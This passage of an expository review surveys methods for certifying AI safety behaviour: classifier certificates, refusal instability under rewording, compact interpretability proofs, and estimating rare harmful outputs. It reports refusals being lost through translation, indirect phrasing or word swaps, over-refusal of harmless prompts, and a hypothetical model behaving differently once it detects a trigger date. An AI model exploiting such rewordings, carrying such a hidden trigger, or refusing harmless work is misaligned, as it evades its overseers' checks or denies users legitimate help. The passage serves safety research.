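The classifiers do miss some real texts. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts used to build the boxes scored far below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.37) and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B (threshold 0.80). One of the missed texts contains a list of insulting generalizations about women.

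Given these misses, the single boxes must have holes. Each box contains every text used to build it, so one missed text is enough. The proofs therefore add little to what the researchers could learn by running the classifiers on the same texts. It would be more informative to draw boxes around only the texts that a classifier flags and check whether those boxes have holes.

The Llama classifier missed some of these texts even though it had caught all 100 harmful texts in its evaluation.

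Kezins and colleagues also calculated a probabilistic certificate. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the activations of the toxic texts and calculated what share of this fitted distribution the classifier would flag. They used two thresholds, one that best balanced misses against false alarms and a cautious one low enough to catch every harmful text in the evaluation, which had 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The table compares the certificate with the evaluation results, all in percentages.

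| Classifier | Certified share | Harmful texts caught | Certified share, cautious threshold | Harmless texts flagged, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90 | 85 | 98 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 100 | 80 | 3 |
| BERT | 55 | 86 | 100 | 59 |

The certified share is a poor guide to how well a classifier works. The Llama classifier performed best in the evaluation, but its certified share is lower than GPT-2's. BERT's certified share reaches 100 percent at the cautious threshold of 0.13, even though at least one text used to fit the distribution scored only 0.070. The calculation is correct for the fitted distribution, but real texts don't follow that distribution exactly.

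Both kinds of certificate cover only the output layer and only toxicity. A guarantee about requests for chemical weapons would need examples of such requests and an argument that the rest of the network maps every new one into the certified region. No one has such an argument, which would have to account for all the layers this method skips.

### Refusals when the wording changes

A guarantee for one prompt would be more useful if models reliably treated other wordings of the request the same way. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested this with 370 harmful requests. They gave five models from 2024 and 2025 each request in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Another model judged whether each reply contained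 useful harmful content, and its verdicts agreed well with a human annotator's.

Depending on the model, 5 to 13 percent of the requests got a safe reply in the original wording but an unsafe reply in at least one other wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied unsafely to 14.9 percent of the requests in their original wording, and to 27.8 percent in at least one of the five wordings.

No single wording was the most dangerous for every model. Translating requests into Chinese raised the share of unsafe replies from 7.6 to 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, while asking indirectly lowered it from 18.9 to 6.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Average refusal rates changed little between wordings because some requests became safer as others became less safe, so a developer who compared only the averages would miss most of these changes.

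Therefore, none of these models refuses every wording of every request in the collection, so a guarantee would have to cover fewer prompts or apply to a modified system. VALID's limit holds for every wording, but only for one reply at a time.

A model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on another, even when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts repeatedly with different random seeds. At a temperature of 1, where the program picks each token according to the model's probabilities, the decision changed between runs for 12 to 24 percent of prompts. At a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most likely token, the figure was still 5 to 12 percent, though some of this came from inconsistent judging. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original prompts five times at a temperature of 0 with two of their models and found no new unsafe replies,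 so random variation probably doesn't explain their results.

In newer models, changing a word can still remove a refusal, but the reply is often harmless. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested word substitutions in harmful requests that Qwen3.5 models had refused. The substitutions removed 19.5 percent of refusals for the model with 2 billion parameters, but only 7.6 percent for the one with 27 billion. For the larger model, the share of replies judged harmful rose by 0.4 percentage points, so counting lost refusals would overstate the harm.

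Rewording can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 safe prompts, 6 to 18 percent switched from an answer to a refusal in at least one wording. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped into paraphrases. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2 percent of them, compared with 4.66 percent for the newer Qwen 3 8B. The researchers also scored how much each refused prompt differed from similar prompts that the model had accepted, using the model's probabilities and representations of the words. By this measure, about half of Llama 2 13B's refusals were seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.4 percent of Qwen 3 8B's. But the score doesn't directly count contradictory decisions, and some of the paraphrases may differ in meaning because the similarity requirement was fairly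 loose.

For deployed systems, it also matters which component refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that a model writes from blocks by filters on its input or output. In a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4 percent and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent, so almost three quarters of the apparent refusals came from the filter. A certificate for the model alone would not cover those blocks, and a certificate for the filter would not cover how the model responds to requests that get past it.

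## Shorter proofs from a partly understood mechanism

Even a partial account of how a network works might make proofs about it shorter, though verifiers don't need one. Such accounts come from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers use a trained network's weights and activations to try to recover the algorithms it has learned. Much of this work is a search for circuits, which are parts of a network responsible for one behavior.

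Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this kind of knowledge makes proofs shorter. They trained transformers small enough to understand, worked out the algorithm the models used, and wrote proofs that used different amounts of that knowledge.

### The largest of four numbers

Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models with different random seeds, and the models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs on average. They also tried the approach on 604 models that take lists of other lengths.

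The models' algorithm has two steps. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies what it attends to into the output. For the input (63, 62, 5, 9), the 63 gets about 77 percent of the attention and the 62 gets nearly all the rest, so the output is 63. The last number also reaches the output by a direct path around the head, but this path and the order of the numbers both have little effect. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

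Each proof shows that a model answers at least a certain share of all inputs correctly. It consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. If the researchers have misunderstood a model, they therefore get a low number instead of a false guarantee. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 of these programs and ran them on all 151 models.

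### How knowledge of the circuit removes cases

The simplest program runs the model on every input. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and uses no knowledge of the mechanism.

A second program uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. A mix of smaller numbers therefore can't pull the answer further from the largest number than the worst of them would if repeated. To prove the answer for (63, 62, 5, 9), the program only needs to check inputs made up of 63, the final 9 and at most one other number, such as (63, 62, 62, 9) and (63, 5, 5, 9). Because order has little effect, the program assumes the worst order each time. This leaves about 87,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, with a few possible counts for each.

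The running time of this program grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof. It guarantees 95.31 percent accuracy on average. This is below the model's true accuracy partly because the model gets some inputs right but gets their simplified versions wrong. If the model failed on (63, 62, 62, 9), the program couldn't count (63, 62, 5, 9) as correct.

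The other 100 programs are subcubic, meaning they avoid going through every combination of three numbers. A number far below the largest gets almost no attention, so a program can use the worst effect any such number could have, without considering each one. Similarly, it can find the worst effect of the direct path once and use that for every possible largest number.

Taking the worst case of each part separately can give a much looser bound than necessary. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of 10y and z − 10y, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The sum equals z, so its minimum is 0. But the minimums of the two parts are 0 and −10, which add up to a bound of −10. A better method first averages the second part over z, which gives 0.5 − 10y, and adds this average to the first part. The total is 0.5 for either y. The remainder of the second part, z − 0.5, is at least −0.5, so the bound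 is 0, which is the exact minimum. Without this averaging, the guarantee of the main subcubic proof falls from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

The table shows the paper's estimates of cost and the average accuracy guaranteed.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92 |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31 |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2 |
| Subcubic, attention scores reduced to their main pattern | 4 million | 67.5 |
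| Subcubic, attention scores bounded without multiplying out the matrices | 2 million | 31.6 |

The figure for brute force looks too high. One run of a model this size takes about 65,000 operations, so 16.8 million runs should take about a trillion. Even by that estimate, the cubic proof requires tens of thousands of times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The last two proofs require no less computation than the main subcubic one at this size, but the attention part of their calculation would grow more slowly if the models handled a larger range of numbers.

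A more accurate description of a model also led to a better guarantee. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and they could guarantee more accuracy for models where this was closer to true. Bounding the copying step still took a lot of computation because Gross and colleagues didn't understand how the weights implement it and had to multiply out the matrices.

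### Why small unexplained terms ruin a bound

The attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so the rest seems safe to ignore. Relying on this gap requires multiplying the matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. The alternative is to reduce each matrix to its own main pattern and bound the effect of what is left over.

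These leftovers, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, are small and look random. A proof can't assume that they are random, so it has to allow for them all combining in the most harmful way. In the simplest version of this proof, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Each entry in the product of the four leftover matrices is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If every term has size e and a random sign, most of them cancel and the sum is typically about 181e. Someone who knows only the size of the terms has to allow for a sum of 32,768e, 181 times as large. For a head in GPT-2 small, whose matrices are larger, the same rough calculation gives a factor of about 6,100.

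More interpretability research may not solve this problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers, apart from the calculation itself. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs for these error terms with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

### Modular addition and combined reorderings

The models in that study had no ReLU units. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 of them. The transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11.

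The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. Averaging two numbers' positions gives a point in the direction halfway between them (or the opposite direction), so the ReLU layer has to double that angle to get the sum. Earlier researchers had confirmed that it does this only by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that each ReLU unit acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The exact area is

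∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and each unit has its own angle φ. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer.

To bound the error of this estimate for all inputs at once, Yip and colleagues used the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2. The curve therefore can't move far from the height of each rectangle, and adding up the possible errors takes one short calculation per unit. For the four frequencies in their main model, this gave upper bounds of 48 to 70 percent on the relative error, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. Errors in neighboring rectangles partly cancel, but the researchers had no fast way to prove how much.

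This bound covers the nonlinear part of one layer and doesn't guarantee any accuracy for the model. Running a trained model on all 3,481 possible inputs would give a much stronger guarantee, since the trained models get every one right. The bound is useful as a test of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for such tests because they measure both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

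Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such a test on 100 networks with one hidden layer. Each network takes two ways of reordering five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings and therefore 14,400 inputs. Their program works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
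2. Run it once to find how far the correct answer leads. The idealized network is symmetric, so the lead is the same for every input.
3. For each input, bound how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which this difference is too small to overturn the lead.

The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but close to 0 percent for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks didn't fit the explanation. For example, some lacked units that the explanation requires.

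Proofs based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of 0 percent every time. Proponents of that explanation had altered the networks' internals and observed effects consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the effects were again consistent with it, so the proof was the stricter test. However, a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program that computes the guarantee may make poor use of the explanation.

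### Certificates for a circuit

All of these networks perform tasks with an exact mathematical definition. A behavior like recognizing dogs has no such definition, and researchers usually collect example photographs, score the network's components on them and keep the highest-scoring components as the circuit. But replacing a few photographs can produce a very different circuit, so the circuit may reflect which photographs happened to be collected.

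In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this with a form of randomized smoothing that deletes examples instead of adding noise. They make 1,000 copies of the collection, delete each photograph from each copy with a probability of 60 percent, and use each copy to look for a circuit. A component is certified as part of the circuit if it appears more than 95 percent of the time, after allowing for sampling error, and as outside the circuit if it appears less than 5 percent of the time. The rest stay undecided and are left out.

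Suppose someone replaces one photograph. That photograph is missing from 60 percent of the copies, so the replacement doesn't affect them. It can therefore lower a component's share by at most 40 percentage points, from 95 to 55 percent, which is still a majority. Two replacements could lower the share to 31 percent, so the settings in the paper's experiments protect against only one edit (the theorem as printed requires fewer than one, but its proof covers one). Protecting against five would mean deleting about 89 percent of the photographs from each copy.

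The paper also claims that the certified circuit stays the same after the edit, but it doesn't prove this. A component whose share falls to 55 percent no longer meets the 95 percent threshold and would drop out. The proof shows only that a certified component keeps its majority, so one edit can't move it from certified inside the circuit to certified outside.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-101, a photo classifier, using 100 ImageNet categories. They ran each circuit on photographs of its category, with every component outside the circuit switched off. With the best of three scoring rules, certified circuits kept 34 percent of the components and recognized 96 percent of the photographs. Ordinary circuits kept 70 percent and recognized 86 percent, and the full network recognized 81 percent.

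These scores are hard to interpret, because a circuit that answered "dog" to every photograph would score 100 percent on dogs. On photographs from other categories, the certified circuits were right only 1 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for ordinary circuits. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the certified circuits are specific to their category, but circuits that gave the same answer to almost every photograph would also produce this result.

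A stable circuit may still behave differently from the network it came from. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with an image classifier over a continuous region of inputs. It also certifies agreement when activations outside the circuit vary within a range. A property of such a circuit could carry over to the full network within that region. But proving the agreement still requires bounding the full network, so the whole proof doesn't necessarily take less computation. Anani and colleagues note that the method has so far worked on small networks and small images.

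### An attention head that keeps its role

Researchers often infer what an attention head does from where it attends on particular prompts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, who also bounded GPT-2's final output, tried to prove that a head keeps attending most to the same token when the prompt's embeddings change slightly.

Kevin Wang and others labeled heads 0.1 and 0.10, in the first layer of GPT-2 small, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second appearance of a word to the first. A later test of both heads used 60 sentences with a repeated name.

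| Head | Expected attention, original sentences | Certified, changes up to 0.0005 | Up to 0.001 | Up to 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

The certificates distinguish two heads that had the same published label. But head 0.1 did not show the expected attention on 24 of the original sentences, so part of the difference was visible without a proof.

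The proof compares attention scores directly, since the token with the highest score always gets the most attention. Scores are products of queries and keys, so the gap between two scores contains squares and products of the changes to the embeddings. Suppose a rival token's score minus the leader's is

−2 + a − a² + 0.5ab

where a and b can be anything from −1 to 1. The second term is at most 1, the third is at most 0 because a square is never negative, and the last is at most 0.5. The total is at most −0.5, so the rival can't overtake the leader. A cruder method that let a² be negative would get a bound of 0.5 and prove nothing.

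For the first layer, these bounds come from formulas that hold for every change in the set. For later layers and the final output, Zhang, Huang and colleagues rely on sampled error estimates. The table shows how often they certified a head's top token in GPT-2 small under changes of up to 0.001, and how often an attack failed to change that token.

| Layer | Certified (%) | Unchanged under attack (%) | Basis |
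|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.2 | 72.7 | analytical |
| Second | 47.9 | 78.1 | sampled |
| Third (one prompt) | 27.1 | 62.5 | sampled |

In the first layer, the method certifies almost everything that could be true. In later layers it certifies less, and its results depend on the sampled error being large enough. For GPT-2's final output, the researchers at first used a safety factor of 1.5 instead of 2. An attack then changed the predicted token inside two certified regions, which showed that those certificates were false. Raising the factor removed both, but because the same attacks had guided that choice, the fact that they later found no counterexample is weaker evidence than it seems.

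A second type of certificate, which guarantees that a head keeps at least a fifth of its attention on a given token, has a more serious problem. In GPT-2's first layer, with changes of up to 0.005, the paper reports this certificate for 85.4 percent of cases, but the property survived an attack in only 44.8 percent. So in at least 40 percent of cases, the attack broke a property that was certified to hold. Sampling can't explain this, because the first-layer bounds are supposed to be analytical. The top-token results for GPT-2 don't have this conflict.

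The researchers also tested BERT-tiny on a region that contained five paraphrases of a sentence. Across three groups of paraphrases, they certified the top token in 43 to 57 percent of cases for one head and 0 to 57 percent for the other. Such a region is more useful for a claim about wording, but the certificates still concern attention in the first layer, not the classifier's answer.

### From a mechanism to a behavior

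An attention head can be stable without doing anything important. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a toy model with two heads to find a marked token, and certified stable attention in 97 percent of cases for one head and 72 percent for the other. Removing the more stable head left accuracy under attack at 100 percent, while removing the other reduced it to 90 percent. The task requires attention to follow the marked token, so a head whose attention never moves may contribute nothing.

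Even for an important head, a proof about its attention covers only one step. In the models that find the largest of four numbers, a proof must also show that the head copies what it attends to and that the direct path can't overturn the result. The direct path has almost no effect on these models' actual answers, but when Gross and colleagues used one crude bound for it, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.00034 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

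Certifying refusal would require the same steps in a far larger model. Suppose researchers proved that some attention heads always attend to the name of a nerve agent when it appears in a prompt. They would still have to prove that later layers turn this into a refusal and that no other part of the model can override it. They would also need to cover requests that describe the agent without naming it. For any part of the model they couldn't explain, they would have to assume the worst-case error, and in a deployed language model the unexplained parts are likely to include most of the weights.

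## Bounding rare failures by sampling or by calculation from the weights

Testing avoids the worst-case assumptions that weaken these proofs, because it uses only the network's outputs. But it can only bound how often the network fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs from some distribution. The probability that n independent trials show no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

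(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a model refuses all of 3,000 randomly drawn requests about chemical weapons, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on at most one in 1,000 such requests. With a higher failure rate, more than 95 percent of such tests would have shown at least one failure.

Showing that a model fails at most once in a billion queries therefore takes about three billion trials without a failure for 95 percent confidence, or about seven billion for 99.9 percent. Few developers run anywhere near that many tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that fails once in a million queries would pass a test of 1,000 queries 99.9 percent of the time,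 then fail about 1,000 times per billion queries in use.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the testers sampled. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the test prompts contain no sign of that date, adding more prompts like them doesn't help.

### Certificates for families of prompts

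A statistical certificate applies the same reasoning to a family of prompts defined by a random procedure, such as filling in a template with many possible names and openings. The tester draws prompts from the family, checks each reply and computes a confidence interval for the share of replies that pass. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues developed such certificates for bias and for knowledge comprehension in two earlier projects that *Lumos* cites.

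The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for any number of trials. If 90 of 100 replies pass, the interval runs from 82.4 to 95.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Its width depends only on the number of trials and passes, so the family can contain more prompts than anyone could run.

However, the certificate doesn't show which prompts fail. An attacker who can choose from the family needs only one failing prompt, and the failure rate could be 3 percent even if the model passes on all 100 prompts tested.

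### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues try to get more information from each test prompt. A model that refuses a prompt once may comply with it the next time, so each prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the probability that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behavior. Two refused prompts can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest ones in a small test give some indication of what to expect from a larger set of prompts.

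Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, a common pattern for extreme values, and fits the law to the ten highest values in the test. For example, suppose Q(100) is 10^-8 and Q(1,000) is 10^-6. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The next tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75 again, giving 4.5, so Q(10,000) should be 10^-4.5, or about 3 in 100,000. By the same step, the forecast for Q(100,000) is about 4 in 10,000.

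Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each and measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence of instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test prompts, was too low 72 percent of the time.

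Some of the forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The specific sentence is also a narrow proxy for harm. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere in each one. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent.

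Low probabilities can still add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent, although no single prompt works reliably. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar arithmetic for the worst prompt. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

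1 − F(τ)^n

If 99.99 percent of prompts are below τ, 10,000 new prompts have a 63 percent chance of including at least one above it. The paper estimated F from 30 percent of a collection of 7,725 prompts and used it to predict the risk on the rest.

Both methods assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The forecasts are useful warnings for a developer, but they are not certificates, because nothing guarantees that the power law continues.

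### An alternative to proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to estimate rare failures from a network's weights. It starts from the problem that the compact proofs in the previous section ran into. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of the network, even those incidental to the behavior.

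For example, suppose an image classifier has a unit that detects short curves and a later unit that uses it to detect longer ones. A proof of how the later unit behaves would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the first unit. A researcher would normally assume no such unit exists unless someone finds one.

Proving that something has no structure is hard in mathematics too. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. But if we treat the digits as random, 1/10 is the obvious estimate, and nobody has found a reason to change it.

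ARC calls this kind of reasoning a *heuristic explanation*. It treats quantities as independent until someone points out a structure that connects them, and then the estimate has to be revised. Its reliability therefore depends on how thoroughly people have searched for such structures, whereas a valid proof never needs revising because it already accounts for every possible structure.

ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the model from the previous section that finds the largest of several numbers. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are.

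### Surprise accounting

To compare explanations, ARC measures how surprising a behavior remains once we have the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a correct guess about a coin flip has a surprise of one bit. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts every fact about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. This prevents an explanation from scoring well just by listing all the answers.

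The worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Seven AND and OR gates combine the inputs in a tree, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A second tree of the same shape takes the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines the results of both trees. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

1. With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so 256 correct outputs have a surprise of 256 bits.
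2. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. Noticing this costs one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 · log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Where the eight inputs enter, one tree has a NOT gate exactly where the other doesn't. Everywhere else, the two trees match. Checking 15 pairs of connections costs 15 bits. The two trees now tend to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 78.1 percent.
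4. Wherever one tree has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Checking seven pairs costs seven bits. The second tree is therefore the exact opposite of the first, so one of them is always TRUE.

The last step uses De Morgan's law, a rule of logic. For example, if a circuit has one gate per tree, and the first tree computes "a AND b" while the second computes "(NOT a) OR (NOT b)", then the second is TRUE exactly when the first is FALSE.

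| Structure noticed so far | Estimated share of TRUE | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates | 78.1% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third explanation hardly improves the total, but the fourth depends on it. The final explanation is a proof, while the earlier ones only make the result less surprising. A heuristic explanation doesn't have to end in a proof, though. ARC expects, for example, that nothing will do better on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, than treating the output as random.

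The total also gives a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. If it is as low as the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behavior, there is no reason to expect one. ARC's author built this circuit by choosing one tree at random and making the other its opposite, so there should be nothing more to find.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later adopted the more practical goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* defines the *matching sampling principle* as the claim that this is always possible. Under this principle, every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm match sampling without relying on samples.

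In symbols, let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a random context, such as a choice of question about the network. The principle says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π of length O(|θ|), such that for every error tolerance ε > 0:

time(G) = O(time(M_θ)/ε²)

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

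The first line gives G about as much time as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right side of the second line is the average squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. With ε = 0.01, for example, G has to be as accurate as sampling 10,000 random inputs. The context c is included because π could otherwise contain the answer.

G must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and G starts with a default estimate of 0 for its output. G then runs the network on 100 of the inputs and gets 1 every time, but has no explanation for this yet. A sampling method would estimate the average output as 1, while a mechanistic one would estimate 100/2^n, because it would keep the default of 0 for the inputs it hasn't run.

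To defend the idea that deduction can always match sampling, ARC argues that an error large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation gives an average output of 0.5 for a circuit with 100 input bits, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps two parts of the circuit share an input, a fact that an explanation can include. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations, which G can check directly.

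Where a network has more structure, estimating the probability of a rare failure could take far fewer samples. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10^-18. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the catastrophe would take about 10^18.

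ARC's program aims for a complete explanation of the network that an algorithm can use, rather than a partial one that people can read. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. The program might therefore certify a narrow behavior without anyone understanding the model, but it would still need a complete explanation.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A second version of the principle is therefore that an algorithm can build the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

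### Rare outputs of small transformers

The first tests on language models favored a different approach. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often a transformer would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They used models with one, two and four layers, and sequences of random tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or parts of Python code. The true probabilities, measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times per distribution, were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

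Wu and Hilton tested two kinds of method. The first, *importance sampling*, draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose the output occurs exactly when the first token is a particular token with a one-in-a-million probability. We can draw that token half the time and count each occurrence of the output as 2 millionths instead of 1. The average is still one in a million, and a few dozen runs are enough to estimate it. Wu and Hilton chose which tokens to draw more often by using gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output.

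*Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to activations from ordinary runs and calculates how often activations drawn from it would produce the output. The best version splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion combinations.

Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives the probability of that output.

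The scoring rule penalized underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new family of scoring rules and a method that breaks a rare event into stages. If each of nine stages happens one time in ten after the stage before it, the event has a probability of 10^-9, but no stage is hard to sample.

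These experiments are far from supporting a claim about refusal. Wu and Hilton studied only a single output token, and their input tokens were independent of one another, unlike the words in a real request.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. The method calculates how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer. For example, suppose the inputs u and v to the small network from the first section are independent standard normal variables. Then u + v and u − v are also normal, with a standard deviation of √2. The average of max(0, z) for a normal z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so h and k each average 1/√π, or about 0.56. Output A is h + k + 0.5, so its average is about 1.63. Sampling would take about 14,000 runs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01.

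In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers are no longer exactly normal. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the deviations from normality using *cumulants*. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from the weights and the previous layer's cumulants. Tracking higher cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

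They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method reaches the same average error as sampling in 1/n of the time, where n is the number of units per layer. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments supported the method for ReLUs. With 256 units per layer, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current software often takes longer to run than sampling.

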